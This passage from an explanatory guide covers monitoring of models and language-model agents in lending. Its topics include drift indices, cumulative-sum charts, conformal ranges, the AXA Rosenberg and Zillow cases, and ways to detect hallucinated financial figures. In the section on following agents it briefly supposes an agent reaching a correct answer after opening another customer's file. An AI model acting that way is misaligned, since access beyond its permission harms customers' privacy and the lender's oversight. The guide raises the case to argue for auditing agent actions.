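Lenders commonly measure data drift with the population stability index (PSI). Staff divide a variable, such as leverage or the model's score, into bands and record the share of borrowers in each band at the baseline. Later they record the shares again and calculate:

PSI = Σ (actual share − expected share) × ln(actual share ÷ expected share)

Here Σ means the sum over all bands, and ln is the natural logarithm. Both factors are positive if a band has grown and negative if it has shrunk. Every changed band therefore adds to the total, so changes in different bands cannot cancel out.

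| Score band | Expected share | Actual share | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lowest | 25% | 15% | 0.051 |
| Lower middle | 25% | 20% | 0.011 |
| Upper middle | 25% | 30% | 0.009 |
| Highest | 25% | 35% | 0.034 |
| **PSI** | | | **0.105** |

By convention, lenders treat an index below 0.1 as stable, one between 0.1 and 0.25 as a moderate change that they should investigate, and one above 0.25 as a major change that may require a new model. An index of 0.105 is just high enough to investigate. The cut-offs are the same regardless of how many bands there are, how many borrowers applied or what a mistake would cost. If staff merge the four bands in the table into two, with 50% expected in each and 35% and 65% observed, the index for the same borrowers falls to 0.093, which counts as stable.

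The index also varies by chance. With ten equal bands and only 100 applications, it will exceed 0.1 more than a third of the time even if nothing has changed. With 10,000 applications, chance will rarely push it above 0.002, so a value of 0.02 is strong evidence of a real change, though the change may be too small to matter. A lender can calculate how much its own index varies by chance and set its limits accordingly.

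The index also doesn't show which way scores moved. If the scores in the table had moved down by the same amounts, it would again be 0.105, although one change means safer borrowers and the other riskier ones. The index doesn't measure whether forecasts are right either. In the leverage example, it is 0.196 when more indebted companies apply and zero when interest rates rise.

A lender that tests 300 inputs every month, each with a 5% chance of a false alarm, should expect about 15 false alarms a month. These take staff time, so it makes sense to concentrate the tests on the most influential inputs and add simple checks for missing values, impossible values and wrong units.

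### Changes in the system's output

A model's score combines all its inputs, so a shift in scores can mean that the inputs have changed in a way that affects the model. It can also mean that somebody has changed the software, which rerunning the frozen test set would reveal.

Staff can also track how many applications the system approves, refuses or refers to a credit officer, and whether different inputs now drive the scores. For an agent, they also need to track details such as how often it fails to find a figure and which document it takes EBITDA from. These measures are available the same day because they do not require ground truth, but for the same reason they cannot show that an analysis is wrong. A model affected by concept drift may keep producing the same mix of scores.

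### Comparing forecasts with outcomes

Once outcomes are known, staff can compare them with the forecasts the system originally made. Banks also call this backtesting, but here the forecasts come from live use, so look-ahead bias is not a concern. A lender can start with payments more than 30 days late, which appear sooner than defaults, although many late payers recover.

A backtest that treats each period separately can miss a small, persistent error, because the results may stay within the normal range every time. A cumulative-sum chart adds the excesses together:

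Sₜ = max(0, Sₜ₋₁ + xₜ − k)

Here xₜ is the number of defaults in month *t*, and k is an allowance set somewhat above the expected number. The sum S never falls below zero, so a long period with few defaults cannot offset a later increase. Staff investigate when S passes a limit, h.

Suppose the model predicts 10 defaults a month, and the lender sets k at 12 and h at 10. Over six months it records 13, 14, 12, 15, 14 and 16 defaults. No single month is alarming, since chance alone produces 16 or more about one month in twenty. But the running sum is 1, 3, 3, 6, 8 and then 12, which passes the limit of 10 in the sixth month.

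If defaults are independent, this chart takes about four months on average to detect a rise from 10 to 15 defaults a month, and about a year and a half to detect a rise to 12. False alarms come more than ten years apart on average. A higher limit makes false alarms rarer but delays true ones.

The chart helps show when an error began, because the sum usually starts to climb from zero around the time of the change. For loans, that is when defaults rose, which may be long after the model started to misjudge borrowers. Staff should therefore also group defaults by the month the lender approved the loans. A rise only among loans approved after March, for example, suggests a change in the model or the applicants, while a rise across loans of all ages suggests a change in the economy.

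### Forecast ranges that adjust themselves

For a quantity such as a house price or a share's volatility, a range is often more useful than a single number. Conformal prediction sets the range from the model's past errors. If 90% of past forecasts came within $20,000 of the sale price, a simple version uses the next forecast plus or minus $20,000 as the range. This range will contain the true price about 90% of the time if new cases resemble the old ones. The exact condition, which drift violates, is exchangeability, meaning that the order of the cases carries no information.

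Isaac Gibbs and Emmanuel Candès proposed a remedy in *Adaptive Conformal Inference Under Distribution Shift* (2021). Their method adjusts the range after every outcome:

αₜ₊₁ = αₜ + γ(α − errₜ)

Here α is the miss rate that the user will accept, such as 10%, and αₜ is the target miss rate at step *t*. errₜ is 1 if the outcome falls outside the range (a miss) and 0 if it falls inside (a hit). The step size γ controls how much αₜ changes after each outcome. With γ = 0.01 and both α and αₜ starting at 10%, a miss lowers αₜ to 9.1%, which makes the next range wider. A hit raises it to 10.1%, which makes the next range slightly narrower. Nine hits offset one miss, so αₜ stays level on average when 10% of outcomes are misses.

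Adding up these updates over T forecasts shows that the difference between the actual miss rate and α equals the net change in αₜ divided by γT. If αₜ falls below 0, the method gives an infinitely wide range, which cannot miss, so the next update raises αₜ. If αₜ rises above 1, the method gives an empty range, which always misses, so the next update lowers αₜ. This limits the net change, which guarantees that the difference shrinks towards zero as T grows, whatever happens to the data. In the example, the actual miss rate must be within 9.1 percentage points of the target after 1,000 forecasts and within 0.9 points after 10,000.

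*Unifying Different Theories of Conformal Prediction* (2025) calls this guarantee weaker than those that apply when the data change less drastically, because it concerns only the average over the whole stream of data. It does not cover any particular forecast, month or type of house. The ranges could contain nearly every price for small flats but miss half the prices for large houses. Misses could also cluster in a crash, when they cost the most.

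The ranges can also meet the guarantee by being too wide to be useful, so staff should monitor their width as well as their misses. If the ranges have to double in width to keep the miss rate at 10%, the model's errors have grown. The method can adjust only after each outcome is known, so it suits daily market forecasts much better than five-year loans.

### How long a vanished edge takes to show

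Even with daily returns, it can take years to detect that an investment strategy has stopped working. How long depends on the strategy's Sharpe ratio, here the average annual return above the risk-free rate divided by its standard deviation. A strategy that earns 10 percentage points a year more than cash, with a standard deviation of 10 points, has a Sharpe ratio of 1.0.

Suppose the strategy loses its edge and now earns only as much as cash on average. If its annual returns have a standard deviation of σ, its average annual return over T years has a standard deviation of σ/√T. The expected annual return has fallen by the old Sharpe ratio times σ, which is the old Sharpe ratio times √T when measured in standard deviations of the T-year average.

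A one-sided test with a 5% false alarm rate places its limit 1.65 deviations below the old average. For the test to have 80% power, meaning an 80% chance of detecting the loss, the new average has to lie another 0.84 below the limit. Together these make 2.49, so the number of years needed is:

T ≈ (2.49 ÷ Sharpe ratio)²

That is 1.5 years for a Sharpe ratio of 2.0, 6.2 years for 1.0, and about 25 years for 0.5, which is longer than most firms would keep a strategy.

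The calculation assumes that returns are independent and roughly normal, that their volatility is constant and known, and that the firm knows the old Sharpe ratio exactly. It also assumes that the edge vanishes completely on a known date and that staff run the test once. Detection is usually harder in practice. If a strategy with a ratio of 1.0 loses only half its edge, detection takes four times as long. A firm that repeats the test every month and acts on the first bad result will also have a false-alarm rate far above 5%, which is one reason to use a cumulative-sum chart instead.

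Using daily returns does not shorten the wait. They provide about 250 times as many observations as annual returns, but each day's expected gain is much smaller relative to that day's volatility, which cancels the benefit. Checking individual forecasts can be faster. If a system predicts the direction of share prices correctly 53% of the time, it takes about 1,700 independent forecasts to detect a fall to 50%. A system that forecasts 100 shares a day makes that many in 17 trading days. Shares tend to move together, though, so the forecasts are not fully independent and the real wait is longer.

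### AXA Rosenberg: an error behind poor returns

AXA Rosenberg was an investment firm whose computer model chose shares largely without human involvement. One component, the risk model, estimated risks, including those shared by companies in the same industry or country. Another, the optimizer, weighed these against expected returns and recommended a portfolio. The model was conventional code rather than a language model, but its failure shows how long an error can go undetected when the results look plausible.

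According to the SEC's *In the Matter of AXA Rosenberg Group LLC* (2011), the firm began using a new risk model in April 2007. Some of its components reported numbers as decimals and others as percentages, and the optimizer's code failed to convert the decimals. A risk of 5%, written as 0.05, would then be treated as 0.05%. The error effectively removed the shared risks from the calculation. The firm's simulations before launch did not reveal the fault, and nobody independently checked the two programmers' work.

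Clients complained about poor returns and about having too much money in certain industries. By the beginning of 2009, a team in London was testing the model in response. In June 2009, 26 months after the model's launch, an employee working on another new risk model compared it with the one in use, noticed unexpected results and traced them to the code.

A senior official then told the employees who knew about the error to keep quiet and leave it uncorrected for the time being. In July, the firm attributed a client's poor returns to market volatility. It finished correcting the error in November and told clients in April 2010. The SEC put the losses at $216.8 million across 608 of the firm's 1,421 client portfolios. The firm agreed to repay that sum and pay a $25 million penalty. The SEC's *In the Matter of Barr M. Rosenberg* (2011) identifies the official as the firm's co-founder, who accepted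 a $2.5 million penalty and a bar from the industry. Both he and the firm settled without admitting or denying the findings.

Market volatility was a believable explanation because the period included the 2008 financial crisis. Returns alone could hardly have disproved it. Even if the error had reduced a strategy's Sharpe ratio from 1.0 to zero, the test described above would have had only a 43% chance of detecting the drop within 26 months.

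The portfolios were better evidence. Staff can calculate the share of money in each industry every day, and an optimizer that takes industry risk into account should keep each share reasonably close to the benchmark's. The clients noticed the excess industry exposure without access to the code. Staff could also have multiplied one industry's risk by ten in a test and checked whether the optimizer bought less of that industry.

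### Zillow Offers: an error in both directions

The American property website Zillow bought, renovated and resold homes through Zillow Offers. The business depended on forecasting prices "accurately three to six months in the future", in the words of Zillow's chief executive, Rich Barton (Fortune, 2021). In November 2021 he told investors that Zillow would close the business. "Our observed error rate has been far more volatile than we thought possible," he said, according to Inman's *Zillow sees revenue tick up as tension mounts over iBuyer fallout* (2021).

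According to an automated transcript of its call with investors, Zillow (2021) had used historical data and simulations to test whether it could forecast prices well enough. It aimed to keep its average result on a home within 2 percentage points of breaking even. Its result was 5.76 points above break-even in the second quarter of 2021, and it expected to be 5 to 7 points below in the fourth. RealTrends (2021) also reports a swing of about 12 points.

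Zillow's second-quarter profit was already a warning, because it was nearly three times the limit the company had set itself. Its forecasts had not kept up with rising prices, so its homes sold for more than it expected. A firm that investigates only losses will miss this kind of error. Zillow chose to speed up its purchases instead, and then price growth slowed sharply, leaving prices still rising but more slowly than the forecasts assumed.

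Homes sold too slowly to reveal the problem promptly. Michigan Public (2021) reports that Zillow bought 9,680 homes in the third quarter and sold 3,032. At the end of the quarter, at least 6,648 of the newly bought homes therefore had no sale price to compare with the forecast.

The error showed up first in the accounts. A company must write down inventory that it expects to sell for less than it cost, and Zillow (2021) recorded a write-down of about $304 million for the quarter. Its annual report put the write-downs for the whole year at $407.9 million, after "unintentionally purchasing homes at higher prices" than it later expected to sell them for. These write-downs relied partly on forecasts of sale prices, and Zillow's inventory losses in the fourth quarter were lower than it had expected.

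The forecasting model does not explain all of Zillow's failure. On 18 October, Zillow stopped signing contracts to buy more homes, citing a shortage of renovation and operational capacity. On 2 November, it announced that it would close the home-buying business, this time emphasising unpredictable prices. The annual report gives both reasons, which are connected because the longer a home waits for renovation, the longer it is exposed to price changes.

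Zillow might have got evidence sooner from homes whose owners asked it for an offer but sold to somebody else. Only about 10% of the serious sellers who asked for an offer sold to Zillow. When the others sell elsewhere, the firm can check its model's estimates against the sale prices without having to buy the homes. Owners are more likely to accept an offer that is too high, so a buyer can overpay on average even if its model's errors average zero across all homes. Comparing the errors for homes the firm bought with those for homes sold to others would show how much of the overpayment comes from which owners accept.

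### What monitoring would show in the lending case

The lender's agent used an adjusted EBITDA of $160m where the policy required $120m. One memo with this error among thousands has no visible effect on any average, and the borrower will probably repay anyway. Staff can detect a repeated error only if they monitor the right quantity.

Suppose the agent writes 200 memos a month, and an update to its language model causes it to use the adjusted figure wrongly in 20 of them. In those memos EBITDA is a third too high, as in the original case, so leverage is a quarter too low. The lender also counts the memos whose EBITDA matches a figure labelled "adjusted" in the borrower's documents. Normally about four a month do, because a credit officer has accepted the adjustments.

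| What staff monitor | One wrong memo | 20 wrong memos a month |
|---|---|---|
| Borrowers' documents | No change | No change |
| PSI of reported leverage | No visible change | About 0.005, far below 0.1 |
| Average reported leverage | No visible change | Down 2.5%, easily due to chance |
| Memos that match an "adjusted" figure | 5 instead of 4 | 24 instead of 4 |
| Defaults | Probably none | No clear signal for a year or more |

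The PSI in the table assumes four equal bands, with 2.5% of the memos moving down across each boundary. If leverage averages 3.0 times with a standard deviation of 1.2, the average falls by 0.075. Detecting that fall takes about 1,600 memos, or eight months, by the same reasoning as for the Sharpe ratio. By counting matching figures, staff can detect the error in the first week, when they find about six matches instead of one. If the increase in matches begins the day after the supplier's update, they also know which memos to re-examine first.

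This works because the agent's behaviour changed. If it had used adjusted figures from the start, the baseline count would have been 24 a month, which would have looked normal. To find an error that was there from the start or happened only once, somebody has to check the EBITDA in an individual memo against the accounts.

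## Checking whether a single analysis is right

To find out whether a memo is right, a credit officer has to check its figures and statements against something else. Tracing a figure to its source and recalculating it gives the best evidence. Checking against accounting relationships or independent sources gives weaker evidence. Asking the same language model again, or having another model review the answer, gives the weakest.

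### How language models get financial figures wrong

Researchers call an output a hallucination when it sounds plausible but conflicts with the source or has no support in it. The term covers errors that need different checks, as these examples from the lending case show (apart from the adjusted EBITDA, they are new inventions):

| Error | Example |
|---|---|
| Invented figure | EBITDA of $135m, which no document supports |
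| Wrong period | EBITDA for the year before last |
| Wrong unit | EBITDA of $120,000 instead of $120m |
| Wrong definition | Adjusted EBITDA of $160m |
| Omitted evidence | A loan that appears only in the notes to the accounts |

An agent can do correct arithmetic on any of these wrong inputs, and the error then spreads to later steps. *Fin-RATE* (2026), a benchmark built on American company filings, also identifies invented trends and failures to reconcile conflicting evidence.

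*FAITH* (Zhang, Fu and colleagues, 2025) measured how often models make such errors even when they have the source. The researchers hid 2,406 figures in sentences from the annual reports of 453 large American companies, then asked models to restore them using the reports' tables and the neighbouring sentences. Claude Sonnet 4 got 95.6% right, Gemini 2.5 Pro 91.9% and GPT-4.1 89.2%. On calculations with three or more quantities, they scored 80%, 90% and 30%, but there were only ten of these. The test probably understates the difficulty of real reports, because the researchers kept only figures that these same three models all judged answerable. Newer models may do better, however.

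Wrong units were common among weaker models. Llama 3.3 70B often gave the right digits without the scale, such as "$150" for $150 million. Correcting these errors alone would have raised its score from 37.0% to 57.7%.

A model can calculate correctly and still get the wrong answer because it omits evidence. In one question, models had to work out what a property fund paid for 90% of a venture that owned a shopping centre. GPT-4.1 and Claude Sonnet 4 answered $55.9m, which is 90% of the centre's $62.1m purchase price. They ignored the venture's mortgage of about $39.7m, which they could have worked out from a table. Subtracting the mortgage before taking 90% gives the correct answer, $20.2m.

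Error rates in live use are harder to find. *K-FinHallu* (2026) describes a field test of a Korean financial chatbot in which human assessors flagged 960 of 2,265 answers as errors. Experts examined 434 of the flagged answers and confirmed 224 hallucinations, including 22 wrong numbers and 11 misunderstood financial terms. If hallucinations were equally common in the other flagged answers, about 21.9% of all answers contained one. This is a rough estimate for one system.

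### Tracing a figure to its source

To trace a figure, the officer looks for the exact page or table cell it came from. If no document contains it, the agent either calculated it or invented it. Even after finding the figure, the officer still has to check that it means the same thing in the source as it does in the memo.

*FinGround* (Guo, Wu and Yiu, 2026) presents a system that automates much of this work. It splits an answer into single claims, then compares each numerical claim with table cells by value, unit, period and entity. The $160m in the lending case would pass all four comparisons, since it is the company's own figure, in the right unit and for the right year. A lender therefore also needs to compare the figure's label with the definition in its policy.

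Companies sometimes restate earlier results, so figures for the same year can also differ between documents. FinGround uses the most recent filing and flags the conflict. Even so, restated figures caused 31% of its false alarms, and hedged wording such as "approximately" caused another 52%.

The system labels each claim as supported, contradicted or unverifiable. Without the third label, it would have to treat missing evidence as proof that the claim is either right or wrong. In a four-week trial, 24 financial analysts reported 27 hallucinations that the system had missed. More than half involved calculations whose inputs the system had not retrieved. The trial had no control group, and the analysts could report only the misses they noticed.

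Tracing starts from the figures in the memo, so it cannot reveal a debt that the memo leaves out. To find such a debt, the officer has to list every debt in the accounts and check that each one is included in the $480m.

### Recomputing with ordinary code

Ratios and totals often don't appear in any document, so staff have to recalculate them. Ordinary code suits this well because it gives the same result every time and people can read its formula. FinGround has templates for 47 financial formulas. It identifies the formula a claim implies, takes the inputs from table cells, and accepts a difference of up to 0.5% to allow for rounding.

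In tests by Guo and Wu's team, claims that required a calculation had the highest hallucination rate of any type, at 28.4%. The team also reports that detectors that treat every claim alike miss 43% of calculation errors. Such detectors typically check whether a passage supports a claim, but a passage can contain both inputs of a ratio without showing whether the ratio is right.

The researchers compared detectors by their F1 score, which combines precision (the share of flags that are right) with recall (the share of errors found):

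F1 = 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall)

FinGround scored 91.4% and five general-purpose detectors scored between 72.8% and 79.1%. The same team built both the system and the test, so an independent comparison might find a smaller gap. FinGround was less reliable on small errors, finding only 71.4% of those where the wrong value was within 5% of the right one. Such errors matter near a policy limit, where an EBITDA figure that is 3% too high can make leverage of 3.55 times look like 3.45 times.

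A recomputation is only as good as its inputs. If the program takes its inputs from the agent's memo, it calculates 480 ÷ 160 = 3.0 and confirms the wrong answer. It has to start from the accounts, which in the invented case might show net income of $28m, tax of $10m, interest of $38m, and depreciation and amortisation of $44m:

28 + 10 + 38 + 44 = 120

That gives the correct leverage of 4.0 times. But if a language model chooses the inputs, it may pick the adjusted figure again. The lender can instead have an officer approve a fixed list that links each term in the policy to a line in the accounts. When a company's accounts don't fit the list, the program should send the file to a person.

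### Accounting identities and units

Some relationships hold in any correct set of accounts. Assets equal liabilities plus equity, and the cash at the end of the cash flow statement normally matches the cash on the balance sheet. A program can test these relationships without knowing which figure is wrong.

*FinVerBench* (Panda, 2026) tested this method on statements from 43 large American companies, changing one number at a time to make 1,942 faulty versions. A program with 15 fixed rules found 52.8% of the errors. It raised no false alarms, which is unsurprising because Panda had chosen rules that hold exactly in the unaltered data. The program found every broken link between statements but only 14.2% of the inconsistencies between years. At the strictest setting, the size of an error made little difference, because the program found an error only if one of its rules covered the altered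 number.

Adding rules did not solve the problem. With 30 rules, the program found every error but also flagged every correct statement. The data omitted some items that companies include in their totals. For example, one rule required capital expenditure to equal all the cash a company spent on investing, although that total also includes acquisitions.

These identities can show that the accounts are inconsistent, but not that the agent used the wrong line from consistent accounts. A more specific rule would reveal the EBITDA error. Subtracting depreciation and amortisation, interest and tax from EBITDA should give net income:

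160 − 44 − 38 − 10 = 68

The accounts show $28m, and the gap equals the $40m of adjustments. This check is the earlier recomputation in reverse, and it can also raise false alarms, for instance when a company has income from businesses it only partly owns.

Unit errors are usually easier to find because they produce absurd results. If the agent reads EBITDA of $120m as $120,000, it calculates leverage as 4,000 times. A limit on plausible ratios, or a comparison with last year's EBITDA, will reveal the error. Neither check is likely to reveal an incorrect figure of 3.0 times, because that is ordinary leverage for a company with loans.

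### Comparing with an independent source

The lender can also compare the agent's figure with one from a data vendor, a tax return or an earlier loan file. This helps only if the other source got its figure in a different way. If the agent and a vendor both copied adjusted EBITDA from the company's presentation, their figures will match, but both will be wrong for the lender's purpose.

Listed American companies file their accounts in XBRL, a format that labels each figure so that programs can read it. EBITDA is not a standard line in the accounts, so a program has to calculate it from other items, including depreciation and amortisation. Panda left out a planned check on those two items because companies labelled them too inconsistently. A small private borrower may not file such data at all, in which case the lender may have to ask the borrower's accountant.

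A disagreement does not show which source is wrong. If a vendor reports EBITDA of $118m and the agent reports $160m, one of them may have made an error, or they may define EBITDA differently. An officer still has to trace both figures.

Some statements, such as a label that describes management's outlook as "cautious", can't be checked against a number. *Validating Large Language Model Annotations* (Hansen, 2026) proposes a test for cases where no reliable benchmark exists. A language model tries to reconstruct the original passage from its labels, and the tester checks whether the reconstruction keeps the original meaning. A label that fails has probably lost something important, but passing is only a minimum requirement.

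### Asking the same question several times

If staff have no source to check against, they can run the same model repeatedly and see whether its answers vary. *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy* (Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues, 2024) presents a way to measure this variation. The method is meant to detect confabulations, the paper's term for answers that are both wrong and arbitrary, meaning that they change with irrelevant details such as the random numbers used to generate them.

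The method has three steps. The model answers the same question several times, usually ten. A program then groups answers with the same meaning, putting two answers together if each implies the other. Finally, it calculates the entropy, a measure of how widely the answers are spread across the groups. In the simplest version, which *HalluScan* (2026) sets out, the formula is:

H = −Σ pₖ ln pₖ

Here pₖ is the share of answers in group *k*. Suppose that the lender runs its agent ten times, and seven answers give leverage of 3.0 times, two give 4.0 and one gives 3.2:

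H = −(0.7 ln 0.7 + 0.2 ln 0.2 + 0.1 ln 0.1) ≈ 0.80

The unit is the nat, which is used with the natural logarithm. Ten identical answers would give 0 nats, and ten different ones would give 2.30. A result of 0.80 is a good reason to look at the file, but it doesn't show which answer is right. Here the most common answer, 3.0, is wrong, and a lender that took a majority vote would choose it.

If all ten answers use adjusted EBITDA, they all give 3.0 times, so the entropy is zero and the error goes undetected. Farquhar and colleagues state that their method does not help with systematic errors. *Semantic Energy* (2025) makes the same objection, with an example in which a model gives the same wrong answer five times.

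Repeated runs can miss an error even if it doesn't appear in every run. If the agent reports the same wrong figure, 3.0 times, in 90% of runs, the chance that ten independent runs all agree on it is about 35%. Many firms also reduce a language model's randomness to make its work reproducible, and at the lowest setting even an arbitrary error may hardly vary between runs.

In the original tests, semantic entropy had an average AUROC of 0.790, meaning that a randomly chosen wrong answer had higher entropy than a randomly chosen right one about 79% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. Entropy based on exact wording scored 0.691. These averages cover 30 combinations of tasks and models. However, the models are now old, and they answered general, scientific and mathematical questions without a source document, so the results are only a rough guide to the method's performance on an agent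 that reads accounts.

*Diversity-Oriented Fine-Tuning for Uncertainty-Based Hallucination Detection* (2026) later measured one of the method's limits by running a small Llama 3 model ten times per question. About 12% of the model's hallucinations were word-for-word the same in every run. The method misses at least that share, because identical answers have zero entropy, as do wrong answers that use different words but have the same meaning. The paper suggests training models to vary their answers more when they are uncertain.

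Computation is another constraint. Ten answers make 45 pairs, and the program may have to compare the meanings of the two answers in each pair. *Hallucination Detection on a Budget* (2025) presents a statistical estimate that needs 41% fewer answers on average for the same performance. Grouping takes little computation when the answer is a single ratio, because ordinary code can round the numbers and compare them. The lender has to choose the rounding carefully, so that 3.0 and 3.04 count as the same answer but 3.49 and 3.51, which are on either side of the limit, do not.

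### Using a second model as a reviewer

A second language model can read the memo and the accounts and report any errors it finds. This costs little to run and works on text as well as numbers, but these models miss some real errors and flag some correct work.

Panda gave 14 language models a checklist and asked them whether sets of financial statements were consistent. False alarms were the main problem. Nine of the models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.6, each flagged at least 95% of the 43 correct sets. Most of GPT-4.1's false alarms came from correct arithmetic on incomplete data. For Cisco, it added up the current assets listed in a simplified statement, got $18.2bn, and reported a conflict with the stated total of $35.0bn. The statement had left out the items that made up the difference.

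The older Claude Sonnet 4 flagged none of the correct sets and found all 62 inserted errors. But some of those errors had decimals that gave them away, and when Panda rounded them to match the other figures, the model found 79%. The checklist may have caused many of the false alarms, because it presented simplified sums as if they were complete. The test is therefore weak evidence of which model is best, but it shows that a lender should try its reviewer on correct memos as well as faulty ones.

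He, Gu and colleagues (2026), in *Are Large Language Models Reliable Reviewers?*, compared how well models and people find errors in financial documents. They inserted 4,123 errors into 973 documents, mostly Chinese, and asked reviewers to find the faulty sentence and name the type of error. The hardest errors required reasoning across a document, such as a growth rate in the text that contradicted a table.

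| Reasoning errors | Share of errors found | Share of flags that were right | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 57.4% | 28.4% | 38.0% |
| People | 44.0% | 84.6% | 57.9% |

GPT-4o found more of these errors than people did, but about 70% of its flags were wrong. People missed more than half the errors, so a general read-through by an officer is not reliable either. GPT-4o is an old model, and it helped to create and filter the errors, which may have affected its score.

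The share of errors a reviewer finds also depends on the type of error. Chen, Zhu and Wang (2026), in *Beyond Binary Detection*, tested a language-model detector on answers about American company filings. It missed between 5.3% and 46.8% of hallucinations, depending on the category, and was better at finding small changes than answers that were far from correct. Hallucinated answers in the benchmark averaged 76.5 words, compared with 35.0 for faithful ones. A detector could therefore score well by flagging long answers, which would not help with a memo of standard length.

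Staff also have to take account of a reviewer's errors when they interpret its results. Suppose that 100 of 1,000 memos are wrong, and that a reviewer flags 80% of the wrong memos and 10% of the right ones. It raises 80 correct flags and 90 false ones. If staff treat its verdicts as the truth, they will put the error rate at 17% instead of 10%. They can correct the estimate if they know both rates:

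(17% − 10%) ÷ (80% − 10%) = 10%

*Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) uses a more elaborate version of this idea that allows a reviewer's reliability to differ between kinds of output. In every version, the lender needs some human-checked memos to estimate the reviewer's reliability. The correction improves the estimate of the overall error rate, but it doesn't identify which of the 170 flags are false.

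### When two models make the same mistake

A lender might have a second model do the whole analysis independently and investigate whenever the two answers differ. Suppose each model is wrong on 10% of memos. If their errors are independent, both are wrong on 10% × 10% = 1% of memos. But if the second model is also wrong on half of the memos the first gets wrong, both are wrong on 10% × 50% = 5%.

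| Out of 1,000 memos | Independent errors | Shared errors |
|---|---|---|
| Both models right | 810 | 850 |
| Only the first wrong | 90 | 50 |
| Only the second wrong | 90 | 50 |
| Both wrong | 10 | 50 |

When the two models share errors, they agree more often, but each is only as accurate as before. The second model is therefore a worse check on the first, though staff may take the agreement as a sign that the analyses are more reliable.

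If both models are wrong, comparing their answers reveals a problem unless they give the same wrong answer. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) measured how often that happens. On one set of multiple-choice questions answered by 71 models, two models that were both wrong chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average, where random choice would give 33%. On another set, with 349 models, the figures were 42% and 13%.

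These percentages apply only to questions that both models got wrong, so they do not show how often a second model fails when the first does. In the invented example, a rate of 60% would mean that 30 of the 50 shared errors raise no alarm. The rate for leverage ratios could be lower, because a ratio can be wrong in many more ways than a multiple-choice answer, or higher, because a prominent "adjusted" figure may lead both models to the same error.

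Buying the second model from another supplier may not help much. Models from the same company shared more errors, but more accurate models also tended to make the same mistakes, even when their suppliers and designs differed. In the set with 71 models, agreement on wrong answers was 2.2 points higher when two models shared a supplier, and about 5.5 points higher when one model's accuracy was one standard deviation higher. A lender that picks the two best models available may therefore get two that fail on the same files.

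Shared errors also distort grading. Kim and colleagues used one model's answers as the answer key for grading other models. This overstated the accuracy of models weaker than the grader, because their wrong answers counted as correct when they matched the grader's. It understated the accuracy of stronger models, because their correct answers counted as wrong when the grader's answer was wrong.

### What makes a reviewing model better

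A reviewer does much better when people give it the right answer. *No Free Labels* (Krumdick, Lovering and colleagues, 2025) found that language models have trouble grading answers to questions they could not answer themselves. High average agreement with human graders can hide this weakness, because easy questions outnumber hard ones. Qwen 2.5 7B, a small model, agreed with human graders more often when given good reference answers than the much stronger GPT-4o did when given model-written ones. The paper's published human-graded data include accounting questions, such as how to report a stake in another company.

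Chen and colleagues raised their detector's accuracy from 80.2% to 95.6% with a prompt that first asks whether an answer contains a hallucination and then asks for its type. But the prompt also tells the detector to compare the answer with the correct one. This is reasonable for grading tests, but a lender doesn't have the correct answer for a new memo. If it did, ordinary code could compare the figures. For live memos, the lender can supply the policy's definition of EBITDA and the figure its own program calculated from the accounts. The reviewer then only has to check whether the memo's text agrees with them.

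Financial training helps only if it fits the task. In tests by He and colleagues, training Qwen3-14B to find errors raised its F1 score by 10.7 points. Fin-R1, a model trained for other financial tasks, scored 3.2%, while the general model they compared it with scored 9.9%. In a small test in *When Financial Fine-tuning Fails* (2026), two models with extra financial training hallucinated more than their base model. A product marketed as a finance specialist is therefore not necessarily a better reviewer.

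### Which checks catch the EBITDA error

| Check on the original memo | Would it reveal the error? |
|---|---|
| Find $160m in the company's documents | No |
| Trace $160m and compare its definition with the policy | Yes |
| Recalculate 480 ÷ 160 | No |
| Recalculate EBITDA from the accounts | Yes |
| Test balance sheet totals and units | No |
| Subtract costs from EBITDA and compare with net income | Yes |
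| Compare with a data vendor's EBITDA | Only if the vendor's figure excludes the adjustments |
| Run the agent ten times | Only if its answers vary |
| Ask a second model, without the policy's definition | Perhaps, but it may make the same mistake |
| Ask a second model, with the definition and the recalculated figure | Probably |

A credit officer can accept some adjustments, so before the program reports a mismatch as an error, it should check for a recorded approval that states the amount.

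The program can check every memo with almost no work, so officers can concentrate on the files it cannot resolve. If tracing EBITDA by hand takes ten minutes per memo, checking all 200 memos in a month would take more than 33 hours. If only 30 of the files contain both an adjusted and an unadjusted figure, checking those would take five hours. The officers should also check a few of the remaining files at random, because the program may miss an adjusted figure with another name, such as "underlying" or "normalised" EBITDA.

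## Following an agent through its steps

An agent can reach the right leverage ratio by a faulty route. Suppose it takes the adjusted EBITDA of $160m and also counts a $160m loan twice, which raises the borrower's debt from $480m to $640m:

640 ÷ 160 = 4.0 times

The ratio and the recommendation to refuse the loan are correct, but both inputs are wrong, and the two errors may not cancel out for the next borrower. An agent can also reach the right answer after doing something it should not have done, such as opening another customer's file. In its June draft, the Financial Stability Board therefore recommends asking whether an agent's actions were appropriate, as well as whether it achieved its goal. To judge the actions, staff need a trace, which records the inputs the agent read, the tools it called, its intermediate results and its actions.

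### How small errors compound

If each step is right with probability p, a run of n steps is free of error with probability pⁿ.

| Steps in a run | Each step right 99% of the time | Each step right 99.9% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 90% | 99% |
| 100 | 37% | 90% |
| 300 | 5% | 74% |

For 95% of 100-step runs to be error-free, the agent can make only about one error in 2,000 steps. To confirm a rate that low at the usual 95% confidence level, staff would have to check nearly 6,000 steps and find no errors.

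The formula assumes that every step is equally reliable, that errors are independent and that nothing corrects them. Real agents depart from all three. If the agent or a separate check corrects nine out of ten errors before they do harm, steps that are 99% reliable effectively become 99.9% reliable, and the share of sound 100-step runs rises from 37% to 90%.

Errors also cluster in difficult files. An agent that makes no errors in 95% of files but gets 20% of the steps wrong in the other 5% still has an average error rate of 1% per step. A lender using such an agent would gain more from identifying the difficult files than from making the agent slightly better at everything.

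One error can make later ones more likely, because the agent builds on its own results. *Can Failed Trajectories Reveal Where Agents Go Wrong?* (2026) describes runs of dozens or hundreds of steps in which a single early decision causes the failure. In an example from *DeFA* (2026), an agent fetched a table of film rankings at step 12, compared two rankings wrongly at step 16 and reported the resulting incorrect count at step 19.

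### What a trace should record

For the lending agent, the record of the step at which it chose an EBITDA figure might look like this:

| What to record | Example |
|---|---|
| Data version | The accounts and the results presentation, with dates and a hash code for each file |
| Prompt | The full instructions, including any definition of EBITDA |
| Tool call | A search for "EBITDA", with one match on the first page of the presentation |
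| Intermediate value | $160m, with its label ("adjusted EBITDA"), period and source |
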